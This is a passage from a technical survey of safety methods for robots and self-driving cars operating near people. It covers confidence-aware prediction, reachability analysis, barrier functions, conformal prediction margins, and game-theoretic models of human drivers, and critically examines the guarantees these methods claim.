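The designers want to limit the chance of a collision over the whole route. To calculate that exactly, the software would have to consider every complete walk the person might take, which is too slow, so it uses the highest collision probability at any single moment instead. The probability for the whole route can't be lower than this figure, but it can be much higher.

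Suppose the drone's route crosses ten paths that the person might take, with a 1% chance of a collision on each. The person will take only one path, so the chances add up to 10%, but the planner's estimate is 1%. Fisac and colleagues accept that their approximation tends to underestimate the risk. They argue that treating the collision risks at different moments as independent would be unrealistic and too cautious, because a person who is in the way now will probably still be in the way a moment later. That is true when the drone hovers in one place, but much less so when it flies across several possible paths.

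A planner could add the probabilities instead, which is just as quick and never underestimates the risk. But if the route has 50 checkpoints, each can contribute only 0.02% on average, and the drone might not find a route. In the later journal version, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues claim only that routes meet the chosen probability "to a good approximation".

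Spreading out the prediction can also make the drone take more risks, the opposite of what the designers want. The test room was 3.66 metres square. If the person were equally likely to be anywhere in it, the probability of their being in a given 30-centimetre square would be only 0.67%. That is below the 1% limit, so the planner would accept any route. The tracking box helps by enlarging the square, and the probability passes 1% once the sides reach 37 centimetres. In a square room twice as wide, the sides would have to reach 73 centimetres.

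Even if the 1% were exact, it would be a high risk for a machine that meets many people. A drone that took this risk with each of 100 passers-by would have a 63% chance of hitting at least one of them.

### Whether replanning makes up for it

Fisac and colleagues reply that the drone keeps updating its prediction and can change course as the estimated risk rises, so it never has to commit to a route. This works if the drone detects the problem early enough and still has somewhere to go.

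In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) calculated how soon a robot can detect that its model of a person is wrong. They treated the robot's belief about the model as part of the state and each human step as an input that changes that belief, then used reachability analysis to find the steps that would reveal a wrong model fastest. In a simulated bookshop, a robot that initially gave its model even odds of being right needed between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds to become 90% sure that it was wrong. The robot observed the person about every 0.45 seconds, so this took two to six observations.

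These are best-case times, for a person who moves in the most revealing way possible. The robot takes longer if it starts out trusting its model, and in cramped corners, where every step that avoids the shelves could be on the way to the door. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that a robot that replans more slowly than this can't react in time, and that robots should be more careful around people in tight spaces.

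The drone then has to get out of the way. At 0.25 m/s, it needs 0.6 seconds to move 15 centimetres, half the width of the collision square. A person walking at 1 m/s covers 0.9 to 2.7 metres before the drone detects that its model is wrong, and another 0.6 metres while it moves. The drone therefore needs about 1.5 to 3.3 metres of warning, even before allowing for tracking error, in a room 3.66 metres wide. This is a rough estimate, because the two calculations come from different set-ups and the drone would start to move away before it reached 90% confidence. But it suggests that replanning is unreliable when the person is already close.

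The walker is also four times as fast as the drone, so there may be no safe set, as in the corridor. Hovering isn't a safe fallback, because the team counts a person walking into a hovering drone as a collision. The planner doesn't check that an escape route remains open. Replanning probably prevents many collisions, but the certificate doesn't include an estimate of how many.

### Forty-eight recorded walks

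To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three environments. They replayed each walk while a simulated drone crossed the same room, and compared the adaptive drone with two others, one with β fixed at 0.05 and one with β fixed at 10. They measured how close each drone came to the person and how long it took to reach its destination.

In the first environment, people walked straight to a goal that the drones knew about. All three drones did about equally well. The low-confidence drone was no slower than the others, though the team had expected it to be.

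In the second, people had to avoid a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map. The adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance from the person, while the other two came closer. It also arrived sooner than they did.

In the third, people walked to two known goals and then back to their starting point, which the drone did not recognise as a goal. The three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

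The overconfident drone flew too close to people avoiding the spill, as one might expect. More surprisingly, the drone with low confidence did too, possibly because its prediction was spread so thinly that few places exceeded the 1% threshold. If so, the adaptive drone did well because its confidence changed, and making a drone less confident won't always make it more careful.

The baselines are at opposite extremes, so a moderate fixed value of β might have closed part of the gap. The experiment is also too small to check the 1% figure. Even 48 walks without a collision would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 6%, and showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take around 300 collision-free walks. The team also flew a real drone around a person, which shows that the software runs fast enough but provides little evidence about rare failures.

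### Sets of sufficiently likely actions

Even when the drone has little confidence in its prediction, it doesn't assume the worst. With β near zero, the model predicts that the person will choose a new direction at random at each step, and random steps mostly cancel out. Ten half-metre steps in random directions typically leave somebody about 1.6 metres from where they started. A person walking straight to a place the drone doesn't know about would be five metres away after ten steps, and the model assigns almost no probability to that position.

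Bansal and colleagues found this problem in a simulation with two known goals, where the person walked straight ahead to a third goal midway between them. The model gave each step a fairly high probability because it led roughly towards both known goals, but it gave too little probability to the whole series of steps. The robot that relied on these probabilities hit the person.

Their alternative uses the probabilities only to decide which actions are possible. An action counts as possible if its probability is at least δ. The software then computes the person's reachable set from those actions alone. It updates its belief along each imagined path, so the set of possible actions can change from step to step. In the example, walking straight ahead counted as possible even with δ at 0.2, and the robot avoided the person.

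The guarantee holds if every action with a probability of at least δ under the person's true intention also has a probability of at least δ under the robot's current belief. The predicted set then contains every position the person can reach by those actions. The robot's probabilities don't otherwise need to be correct.

The three-step example shows how this can fail. At 99% confidence, the predicted probability of a sidestep is 0.3%, so with δ at 0.1 (10%) the set contains only steps towards the goal. Each predicted step then raises the software's confidence that the next will be the same. If the person steps sideways, all three kinds of step pass the threshold from then on, but the first sidestep was outside the set. To include it, the designers would have to lower δ to about 0.3%, which would also admit the backward step and bring the model close to the worst-case one.

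The threshold also doesn't translate directly into a chance of collision. *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior* (Shih, 2019) used data from eight people steering simulated vehicles to build nested reachable sets that contained their paths with probabilities from 75% to 100%. A designer can then choose a larger set to get a higher probability, at least for people like those eight.

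### Confidence in a neural network's forecast

Recomputing a reachable set whenever confidence changes is usually too slow for a moving car. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) trained a neural network in advance to represent the sets for many ranges of steering and acceleration. The car looks up the set that fits its current confidence, and the check takes about 0.004 seconds.

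The predictions of other drivers came from Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts steering and acceleration as bell curves. When the forecasts fit badly, the software divides each curve's variance by β, which can fall from 1 to 0.03, making the curve up to 5.8 times as wide.

The researchers tested the method on two recorded scenes, chosen because the forecaster was likely to do badly on them. In one, a driver made a U-turn from the far lane as the self-driving car approached at 21 m/s. With the confidence adjustment, the simulated car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and braked comfortably. Without it, the car detected the danger at 10 metres, braked as hard as it could and still hit the other vehicle in the junction. In the other scene, a driver ran a stop sign. The simulated car detected the danger at 48 metres with the adjustment and at 6 metres without it, and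 again crashed only without it.

These are large differences, but the researchers tuned the lowest value of β by hand on the same two scenes. They don't report how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic, so the loss in performance is unknown.

The range of actions covers only the middle 7.5% of the forecast for each control at full confidence, and about 41% of the original forecast at the lowest confidence. The resulting set of possible positions still takes up a lot of road, because the modelled driver may hold the most extreme permitted steering or acceleration for three seconds. The set contains every place the other car could be if the real driver stays within the range and the network has learned the set correctly. Neither condition is certain, and the network also simplifies how the limits change over time.

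### Faster predictions for several people

The 2018 drone had to deal with only one person. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) sped up the same kind of prediction by simulating 8,192 possible walks in parallel on a graphics processor. Their method can update the prediction for one person about 125 times a second. They report a 300-fold speed-up over a simple version on an ordinary processor, although the speed-up over a well-compiled version is about 29-fold.

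They tested it on a wheeled robot in a room with up to five people. With five people, the software made about 11 predictions a second and the robot averaged 0.7 m/s. With two people and a different planner, the robot reached 1.1 m/s, more than four times the drone's planning speed.

Faster computing shortens the delay between the drone seeing a step and responding to it. But it can't give the drone more evidence about what the person is doing, so it only partly addresses the objection to relying on replanning.

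The robot also has weaker protection than the drone, with no formal guarantee. A predicted collision probability of 10% or more adds a large penalty to a route but doesn't forbid it, and the planning doesn't account for tracking error. If one of the two planners found no clear route in time, the robot kept following its previous route. The team reports near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and a poor fit between the model and real people, who often changed course because of the robot. They suggest adding a method like FaSTrack.

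Around several people, the predictions at first filled most of the free space and made the robot too cautious. Lu and colleagues then assumed that anyone the camera saw standing still would not move fast. This gave the robot room to move, but it has the same weakness as the factory arm that expected a stationary worker to stay put.

### Barrier functions that allow for uncertainty

A barrier function can use a forecast too. In *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2025), Busellato, Cunico and colleagues describe a robot arm that predicts a worker's hand position over the next second. A neural network gives both the most likely position and the uncertainty around it. In the notation used for the corridor, the barrier function is

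h = d − d_min − m

where d is the predicted distance between hand and arm, d_min is the minimum distance, and m is an extra margin that grows with the uncertainty. The controller applies one barrier condition to the hand's current position, with m at zero, and another to the forecast.

The team first tested the arm with a wooden hand that a second robot moved in upward jerks, then with a human operator making similar movements. The table shows the average number of times per run that the arm came more than a centimetre too close.

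| Barrier function based on | Wooden hand (5 runs) | Human operator (3 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Current position only | 43.0 | 94.3 |
| Forecast position | 13.3 | 34.3 |
| Forecast position and uncertainty | 0.2 | 2 |

The improvement did not slow the human task, which the arm using uncertainty finished slightly sooner, in 5.3 seconds. But there was only one operator, who followed instructions, and the baselines may have been unusually weak. In the wooden-hand test, all the controllers used an α of 125 per second. This allows an arm to approach a stationary hand at 1.25 m/s with only a centimetre to spare, so the barrier hardly slows it until the last moment. The comparison also lacks a controller with a larger fixed minimum distance, which would show how much of the benefit comes from measuring uncertainty and how much from staying further away.

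The method gives up the usual barrier guarantee in two ways. The extra margin can never exceed d_min, however uncertain the forecast is. The controller may also break either condition for a penalty, because otherwise it might find no permitted command. A system that may break its barrier condition no longer has forward invariance, so the results are only evidence of good performance. The limit didn't always hold, with two violations per run when there was a human operator.

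The accuracy of the uncertainty estimate also matters. At one second ahead, the network's 90% ranges covered 90.7% of actual hand positions, but its 99% ranges covered only 97.6%, so the hand fell outside them more than twice as often as it should have. This makes the forecast least reliable for the rare, large movements that matter most for safety. Designers can instead set the margin from measured forecasting errors, but *CoCoNav* (2026) points out that for pedestrians these errors change with the surrounding crowd.

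## Robots in crowds with error margins learned from data

A robot that keeps a margin around one person's predicted position can usually get past them. In a crowd, the margins can overlap until no path counts as safe. Trautman and Krause described this form of the freezing robot problem in 2010.

In the simulations for *CoCoNav*, the robot has a radius of 35 centimetres and each person a radius of 25, so the robot needs 1.2 metres between two people's centres to pass between them. If they are three metres apart, 1.8 metres are left over, or 90 centimetres for each person's margin. If the uncertainty about each person grows by 30 centimetres for each second of the forecast, the predicted gap closes after three seconds. When every gap ahead closes in the forecast, the robot stops or takes a long detour, although people would almost certainly have left it room.

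*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument from earlier work that a robot can freeze even if it predicts each person perfectly, unless it also has a model of how people and robots cooperate. For example, a robot that needs a gap of 1.2 metres will find none in a row of people walking towards it a metre apart, even though real people would step aside.

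One early remedy, Interactive Gaussian Processes, assumes that everyone present works together to create paths that everyone can follow, according to *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020). This is usually true of people who have seen the robot, but not of someone reading a phone. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) instead had the robot predict where it might freeze and steer around that area. They report over 80% less freezing in difficult scenes.

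Designers can also reduce freezing by making each margin no larger than necessary. For that, they have to measure how wrong the forecasts are.

### A margin from 99 walks

Conformal prediction turns measured errors into a margin, and it works with any predictor. The designers record, say, 99 walks that they did not use to train the predictor. They measure the forecast's error on each walk, sort the 99 errors, and use the 95th smallest as the margin. If that error is 60 centimetres, the robot treats everywhere within 60 centimetres of a forecast position as occupied.

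When the robot meets a new person, that person's walk adds one error to the 99 recorded ones, making 100. If nothing distinguishes the new walk from the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. In general, with n recorded walks and a permitted error rate e, the margin is the kth smallest recorded error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − e) rounded up. A 5% error rate requires at least 19 recorded walks. With fewer, k is larger than n and the margin has to be infinite.

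The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 walks is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging population meet this condition. If the margin is measured on weekday commuters and used on Saturday among families, the condition fails because the Saturday walks are identifiably different, and the guarantee no longer applies. The argument doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve or the predictor to be accurate, but a bad predictor produces a large margin.

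The 95% is also an average over people. Suppose 90 of every 100 walkers are adults who always stay inside the margin, and 10 are children, half of whom leave it. The overall coverage is 95%, but a child has only a 50% chance of being covered. Designers won't see this in the calculation unless they check children separately.

Binny and Dixit (2025) point out in *Who Moved My Distribution?* that the guarantee also averages over calibration sets. Designers usually collect one set of walks and keep using it, and that set may be unrepresentative. With 99 walks, about one set in a hundred gives a margin that covers less than 89% of later walks. Binny and Dixit correct for this by choosing a stricter error rate at the start.

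### Covering a whole path

As with the drone's 1% threshold, a limit on the risk at each moment can understate the risk over a whole route. To keep the total risk to 5% over a 20-step forecast, the designers could allow each step only 0.25%, but then they would need at least 399 walks.

A simpler solution is to record only the largest error in each walk. The 95th smallest of these 99 maxima covers a new person's entire path with 95% probability, and 19 walks are again the minimum. But forecasts are usually worst several seconds ahead, so the robot has to keep the same large distance even from where it expects somebody to be in half a second. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by dividing each error by a typical error for that step before taking the largest in each walk. If the typical errors are 10 centimetres at one second ahead and 40 at four,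 and the 95th smallest of the maximum ratios is 2, the margins are 20 and 80 centimetres.

Much of this work starts from a planner that Lindemann and colleagues published in 2023. At every step, the distance between the planned route and each person's forecast position must be at least the required separation plus the margin. If such a route exists, and people behave as they did in the recordings, the chance that the robot ever gets too close to someone is at most the chosen error rate. If no such route exists, the robot freezes as before.

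### Margins that adjust over time

Dixit and colleagues published an adaptive version in the same year. It doesn't need exchangeability because the robot keeps correcting itself. A rule in *CoCoNav* that adjusts the margin directly shows the idea most clearly. With a target error rate of 5% and a step size of 10 centimetres, the margin grows by 9.5 centimetres whenever somebody ends up outside it and shrinks by half a centimetre whenever they don't. The two changes balance when there is one miss for every 19 successes, however people behave.

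This gives an average over time. A robot that spends 19 minutes in an empty corridor and one minute in a crowd could be wrong for that entire minute and still meet a 5% target. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) add in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* that the average reaches the target only as time goes to infinity, so the robot may need a long period of practice among the people it is meant to protect.

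*CoCoNav* gives an explicit finite-time bound on the share of steps with too little clearance. That share is at most the sum of the target rate, the share of steps in which the robot has lost track of somebody, the share in which it can find no action that passes its check, and a slack term. The slack falls only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the constant that sets its size is 1, the slack is still about 20 percentage points after 3,000 steps and 11 points after a million. Designers can choose a smaller constant, but the margin then jumps to infinity sooner after a run of misses.

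The adaptive planner can also freeze. In simulated tests with eight people walking towards the robot, a version of it took 102 seconds on average to cross a ten-metre square, and never succeeded within the time limit. CoCoNav took 39 seconds and succeeded in 90% of trials. CoCoNav first plans a route in which entering a margin is penalised but not forbidden, then checks that route against the margins. If the route fails, the robot tries a list of slower manoeuvres, and brakes if none passes.

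In each of the nine settings in that comparison, CoCoNav reached its goal in time in at least eight of ten trials and collided in at most one. In a separate test with eight people moving in random directions, it always arrived in time but collided in 20% of trials, while the adaptive planner arrived in time in 20% and collided in 10%. The team also ran CoCoNav on a four-legged robot but published no collision figures for it.

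### Data for a place that has changed

Rahaman and colleagues try to keep the stronger guarantee, which applies to each journey instead of over time, when conditions differ from those in the recordings. They assume the robot can observe a quantity, such as traffic density, that indicates how people's behaviour has changed. A generative model learns how forecast errors depend on this quantity. The robot then uses the model to generate artificial errors for the conditions it observes and calculates its margin from them.

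The artificial errors won't match the real ones exactly, so the margin includes an extra amount for a mismatch of up to r. The assumption that the mismatch stays within this limit replaces the assumption of exchangeability. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know r without prior knowledge of the new conditions. They estimate it from a small amount of data collected in those conditions, or from the most similar conditions they have already seen.

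They tested the method in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. In ten variations, the agents moved slightly faster than in the original data and headed for points up to about 75 centimetres to the side. They trained the generative model on five of these. Margins that included the extra amount met the 90% coverage target in all ten variations and prevented nearly all collisions. With a margin from the original data, the robot collided often when it planned its route once and followed it. Replanning prevented many of these collisions even though coverage was still poor.

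With enough artificial data, the calculation took up to half a second per step, but each step in the simulation lasts an eighth of a second. The calculation would have to be faster before a robot could use it this way. The method also doesn't account for changes that the robot itself causes, which the team plans to study later.

### When people respond to the margin

Suppose a robot records how people walk and calculates an error margin of 60 centimetres. With this margin, it slows down earlier and swings wider around people. Those who used to dodge it may walk straight on, and others may hesitate because they can't tell what it is doing. The recorded walks no longer describe how people move around the robot. If it measures its prediction errors again, it gets a new margin, drives differently, and changes people's behaviour once more.

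When a robot's behavior changes, people respond to it differently, which undermines the guarantee even if the people and the place stay the same. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this interaction-driven shift a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Recording more walks beforehand doesn't help, because they would all show people responding to the robot's old behavior.

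The shift can make a margin too large or too small. Binny and Dixit simulated vehicles that avoid one another, using a margin calibrated once beforehand. With two vehicles, the other vehicle left the margin only 0.3% of the time, against a target of 15%. The margin was far too large and sometimes caused a deadlock. When three vehicles all used margins, vehicles left them 40.4% of the time, against a target of 10%.

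Several teams have tried to repair the guarantee. None of the tests described below involved real people.

### Simulating the response before moving

In Huang and colleagues' method, the robot first plans a route with no error margin, then runs several simulations in which it follows that route and the people around it react. It uses the forecasting errors in these simulations to set a margin, then plans again. It can repeat this up to a set number of times before it moves.

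The guarantee assumes that the simulated people react as real ones would and that the process converges, meaning that another round would not change the plan or people's responses to it. The guarantee also weakens as the crowd grows, because Huang and colleagues calculate a separate margin for each step and add the error rates over people and steps. With ten people, five steps and a 5% error rate, the lower bound on the probability of avoiding everyone is 1 − 0.05 × 10 × 5, or −1.5, which is too low to guarantee anything. An error rate of 0.1% would raise the bound to 95% but would require a much larger margin.

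In 100 test runs with ten people, the method's error margins contained a person's path over the next 1.25 seconds 93% of the time. Margins calculated beforehand from simulations without a robot, as in Lindemann and colleagues' work, did so 85% of the time. Both rates exceeded the 75% that the theory guarantees for one person. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98% of runs with the new method and 99% with the old one, so the higher coverage did not make it measurably safer.

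ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance algorithm, controlled the people in both the robot's simulations and the test, so the robot had a nearly perfect model of how the people in the test would behave. Huang and colleagues think this is why one round of simulation worked about as well as ten, and they expect real people to require more rounds. But extra rounds can't correct a simulator that is wrong about people, because the margin would converge to a value that fits the simulated crowd.

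### Recalibrating until the margin settles

Huang and colleagues assume that the margin converges, and Binny and Dixit work out when it does. They use a margin for a while, collect new data, recalibrate and repeat. Their result depends on how much people's paths change when the margin changes, and how much the margin changes when the paths do. If the product of these two sensitivities is below 1, each round changes the margin by less than the one before, and the margin settles at a single value. For example, if the product is 0.5, a change of 40 centimetres leads to a change of at most 20 in the next round, then 10, then 5.

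At that value, the data describe people responding to the robot as it now behaves, so the usual guarantee holds again. The table compares a single calibration with four rounds of recalibration, using 200 test runs for each. For the last row, the team also retrained the predictor in every round.

| Method | Outside the margin (2 / 3 vehicles) | Collisions (2 / 3) | Success (2 / 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
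| Target | 15% / 10% | – | – |
| Calibrate once | 0.3% / 40.4% | 0.0% / 2.3% | 90.5% / 88.5% |
| Recalibrate | 12.4% / 11.0% | 0.5% / 1.0% | 96.5% / 87.5% |
| Recalibrate and retrain | 4.1% / 7.1% | 1.5% / 0.0% | 97.0% / 97.0% |

Binny and Dixit report an improvement in success of "up to 9.6%", which is the relative increase from 88.5% to 97.0% with three vehicles, or 8.5 percentage points. This gain came from the version with retraining. Recalibration alone succeeded slightly less often than a single calibration, although it brought the margin close to its target. With two vehicles, success rose because deadlocks became less common, but collisions became slightly more common.

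The margins did not always settle either. With three vehicles and no retraining, they began to change again when the team continued past the fourth round, and Binny and Dixit conclude that the equilibrium they were looking for is unstable in this case. The product of the two sensitivities was therefore probably not below 1.

The early rounds would also be unacceptable among real people. Before the first recalibration, 33% of trips with three vehicles ended in a collision. The figure was 58% in the version with retraining, where the vehicles began by ignoring one another. The guarantee applies only at the end of the process, so it would not protect people in the earlier rounds.

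### Limiting how much people can change

To keep every round safe, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues start with a margin large enough to be safe however people respond, such as two metres, and reduce it gradually. They assume a limit on how far people's paths can change when the robot changes its behaviour by a given amount, instead of assuming exchangeability.

Let r be the current margin and q the margin that the latest data would support. The number κ is the most that people's positions could change, in metres, for each metre by which the robot changes its margin. The new margin must cover q and the response to the change:

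new margin ≥ q + κ × (size of the change)

When q is below r, the smallest margin that satisfies this is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). Suppose r is 2 metres, q is 0.5 metres and κ is 0.25. If the margin shrank by 1.5 metres, straight to 0.5, people could move up to 0.375 metres further from the forecast, which would put them outside the new margin. The formula instead gives 0.8 metres, a reduction of 1.2 metres. People could then move up to 0.3 metres further from the forecast, which the new margin exactly covers, since 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If q is again 0.5 metres in the next round, the margin falls to 0.56 metres.

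This formula requires κ to be below 1, and the proof that the margins converge requires κ to be below 1/3. Each round also takes a lot of data. The team ran its simulated car past a pedestrian 1,000 times between changes.

The car repelled that pedestrian at up to 1 m/s, an effect deliberately left out of the predictor. The gradual method's margin settled at about 0.78 metres, and the method met its 90% coverage target throughout. A 0.54-metre margin, calibrated only once, covered almost none of the pedestrian's paths. Recalibrating without the correction also reduced coverage to nearly zero in the first rounds, but it recovered when the margin stopped changing.

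These failures are less alarming than they sound, because the pedestrian was moving away from the car. A person can leave the predicted region by backing off as well as by stepping forward. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) makes this point about crowds, where someone who yields differs from the forecast but gives the robot more room. A robot that treats every error as a danger will become more cautious when people make way for it. The paper proposes estimating which pedestrians are likely to respond and using the estimate to adjust a cautious navigation system.

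In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others and reduced its margin from 8 metres to about 1. With κ set to 0.6, the safety proof could apply but the convergence proof could not. The drone avoided collisions under all four methods, including those that ignored the shift. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The test therefore shows that the margin can shrink, but not that the correction improves safety.

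### Limiting the size of the error

The conformal margins described so far control how often a forecast is wrong. Conformal risk control instead limits the average of some measure of harm, so a large error can count for more than a small one. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a barrier function. This method bases its extra margin on measured errors, rather than on a neural network's own estimate of uncertainty as Busellato and colleagues did for their robot arm.

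In the corridor example, the robot had to keep its speed v below αh − w, where w was the fastest that a person could approach. If the robot has a forecast ŝ of the person's approach speed, it can use that in place of w and subtract a margin λ for errors:

v ≤ αh − ŝ − λ

The designers choose the smallest λ for which the average error beyond λ, counting errors smaller than λ as zero, stays below a chosen risk level. They give recent data more weight, and the theory adds a term for how far the data are from being exchangeable. The unknown is then the size of this term instead of whether the data are exchangeable. Gonzales and colleagues say the term is difficult to compute but likely to be small if conditions change gradually.

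A low average still allows occasional large errors. The team converts the average into a probability with Markov's inequality, under which a non-negative quantity with average m exceeds m/p at most a fraction p of the time. With a risk level of 0.01 and a permitted failure probability of 1%, the robot must subtract a further 0.01/0.01 = 1. In the corridor this would be 1 m/s, a large part of the 1.6 m/s in the worst-case rule. Each additional 0.01 of departure from exchangeability would add another 1 m/s. The algorithm as published subtracts only λ, so it would not provide the 99% guarantee even with a perfect λ.

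The team simulated 100 head-on encounters with one person and 500 trips through a crowd. One version used a fixed λ, and another used a neural network to adjust λ to the situation.

| Barrier filter | Collisions (one person / crowd) | Reached the goal (one person / crowd) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 16.0% / 38.8% | 100% / 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 0.0% / 10.2% | 14.0% / 31.6% |
| Adjusted margin | 2.0% / 3.0% | 78.0% / 84.8% |

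Adjusting the margin helps. With the fixed margin, the robot rarely reached its goal, and in the crowd it also had more collisions, perhaps because a robot that stays among people longer has more chances to be hit. But the adjusted version still missed its 99% target, which Gonzales and colleagues attribute to errors in the network that estimates λ. The guarantee would also apply only to each tenth of a second separately, not to a whole trip.

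The simulated crowd came from a model trained on recordings of pedestrians with no robots present, so it could show how pedestrians move around one another but not how they respond to a robot. The team also calibrated λ with a different robot controller from the one it later tested, which is the circular problem again. They list distribution shift first among the method's limitations.

### Can anyone check how people respond?

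The repair by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues gives the clearest guarantee, but it depends on a limit on how strongly people respond to changes in the robot's behaviour, and nobody has measured that limit. Experiments can show that a proposed limit is too low but not that it is high enough, because it has to hold for every person and every change, including those that nobody has tried.

The team derives the limit from how strongly a pedestrian responds at each instant. Small responses can compound, so the limit grows very quickly as the forecast gets longer. For the team's own simulated pedestrian, assuming that the car stays at least 0.8 metres away, the formula gives roughly 190 metres of movement for each 1 m/s change in the car's velocity. Under this limit, a change of 0.1 m/s could move the pedestrian 19 metres in five seconds, although the car can't push them faster than 1 m/s. Designers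 can also estimate the limit from data, which gives a usable number, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimate is.

Real pedestrians also decide whether to cross. Suppose a car approaches 0.1 m/s more slowly, and this is just enough for somebody to cross instead of waiting. After three seconds of walking at 1.4 m/s, they are 4.2 metres from where they would have been, which is a response of 42 metres for each 1 m/s change in the car's speed. If a one-metre change in the margin alters the car's velocity by 0.2 m/s, κ is above 8, far over the limit of 1.

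Binny and Dixit's assumption seems easier to defend at first, because it concerns the population rather than each individual. If one more pedestrian in a hundred crosses because the car is slower, the pedestrians' average position changes by only about four centimetres. Researchers could measure this by driving a robot past a few hundred people in two slightly different ways.

The margin, however, depends on the least predictable people. Suppose 96% of pedestrians stay within half a metre of the forecast and 4% cross unexpectedly, ending up four metres from it. A 95% margin is then half a metre. If the robot's new behaviour raises the 4% to 6%, people's average position changes by at most a few centimetres, but the margin grows to four metres. Binny and Dixit argue that under mild assumptions the margin changes no more than the paths do. In this example it changes about 50 times more than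 that rule allows, and the example is plausible on a street where most people wait and a few don't.

Designers can avoid the need for such a limit by testing the finished robot. The circular problem arises because each new margin changes how the robot behaves. If designers fix the margin and the rest of the robot's behavior, they can measure how new groups of people respond. If 59 randomly chosen people all stay within the margin, the designers can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the population they were chosen from would too. The recovery in the car simulation after the margin stopped changing suggests that this would work.

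They would still have to protect those 59 people during the test, for instance by using a light, slow robot and starting with a wide margin. The result would apply only to that robot in that kind of place, and any change to the margin would require a new test. A long period of use would also require one, because regular passers-by may get used to the robot and respond differently.

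## A car that infers what a pedestrian intends

An error margin measured from recordings stops being accurate when people respond to the robot. Designers can build that response into the robot's model of human behavior. Many drivers slow down for a merging car, so a self-driving car that expects this can take a gap that a worst-case analysis would rule out. Other drivers don't slow down, and the car has to observe a driver for a moment before it can distinguish between the two. Its safety proof has to cover that observation period.

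### Drivers who lead and drivers who follow

In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) treat two cars meeting at a roundabout as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses first, allowing for how the follower will respond, and the follower then chooses the best response. The safety game in the corridor was zero-sum, but here both drivers want to make progress, drive smoothly and avoid a crash.

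The human may be leading or following, so the car models both cases and checks which better explains the human's recent driving. It also estimates the model confidence β, as the drone did, in case neither fits. The car uses these estimates to assign a probability to each path the human might take over the next two seconds. It discards paths with a probability below 0.001 and finds the most extreme steering and acceleration in the rest. It then uses those extremes as the limits on the human's actions in the usual worst-case safety game.

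If the human seems to be giving way, the bound shrinks and the car can merge. If the human's driving fits neither role, β falls and the bound widens towards including everything the other car can physically do.

The team simulated 20 encounters with each of three kinds of driver in two traffic situations. The table shows the average number of time steps per encounter in which the safety filter overrode the car's planner.

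| Simulated driver | Roundabout: fixed bound | Roundabout: adaptive bound | Highway: fixed bound | Highway: adaptive bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the game well | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Plays it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Ignores the car | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

When the other driver at the roundabout played the game well, the adaptive filter intervened 80% less often and the car's score for driving quality rose by 28%. When the other driver ignored the car, the adaptive filter brought almost no improvement, as the designers intended. There were no collisions in 20 encounters, but that result is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 14%.

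Both parts of the model were necessary. When the team removed β, the car relied completely on the game and hit the driver who ignored it in 25% of encounters. When they kept β but removed the game, the filter intervened about as often as with the fixed bound, even around a cooperative driver.

Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded interactions between human drivers. The adaptive filter would have flagged fewer of them than the fixed one, but it still flagged some manoeuvres that real drivers had completed. Recorded drivers can't react if the other car behaves differently, so the replay measures how cautious the filter is but not how safe it is.

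### Counting on what the car will learn

This filter updates its bound as the car's beliefs change, but each safety calculation assumes the current beliefs won't change. The car can therefore be too cautious, because it plans as if it will never learn what the other driver wants. It can also be too confident, because it plans as if an intention it has ruled out can never become likely again.

Bajcsy and colleagues showed that a car can benefit from planning for what it will learn later. They simulated a self-driving car turning left at a junction while an oncoming driver might go straight or turn. One planner guarded against both possibilities throughout, while a second did so only until a chosen moment and then followed the plan for the likelier one.

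When the team guessed that moment at a third of a second and the car initially treated both possibilities as equally likely, the average smallest gap between the cars was −0.76 metres, meaning they overlapped. The team then used reachability analysis to calculate the longest time the car could need to become 90% sure. Using that time raised the average smallest gap to 0.55 metres. The car also finished 3.4 metres from its goal, compared with 6.9 metres for the planner that guarded against both possibilities throughout.

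That car learns about the other driver only by watching. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the car's learning inside the safety game, so the car can also act to learn more. The state now has two parts: the physical situation x and the car's belief b, which gives a probability to each type of person the car might be facing. A type can be a kind of road user, such as a pedestrian, or an intention, such as crossing to a particular spot.

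Each type has a known set of possible actions. The human action bound A(x, b) is the union of the sets for all types whose probability is at least a threshold ε. The recursion from the basic safety game becomes

V(x, b) = min{ g(x), max over u, min over a in A(x, b), of V(next x, next b) }

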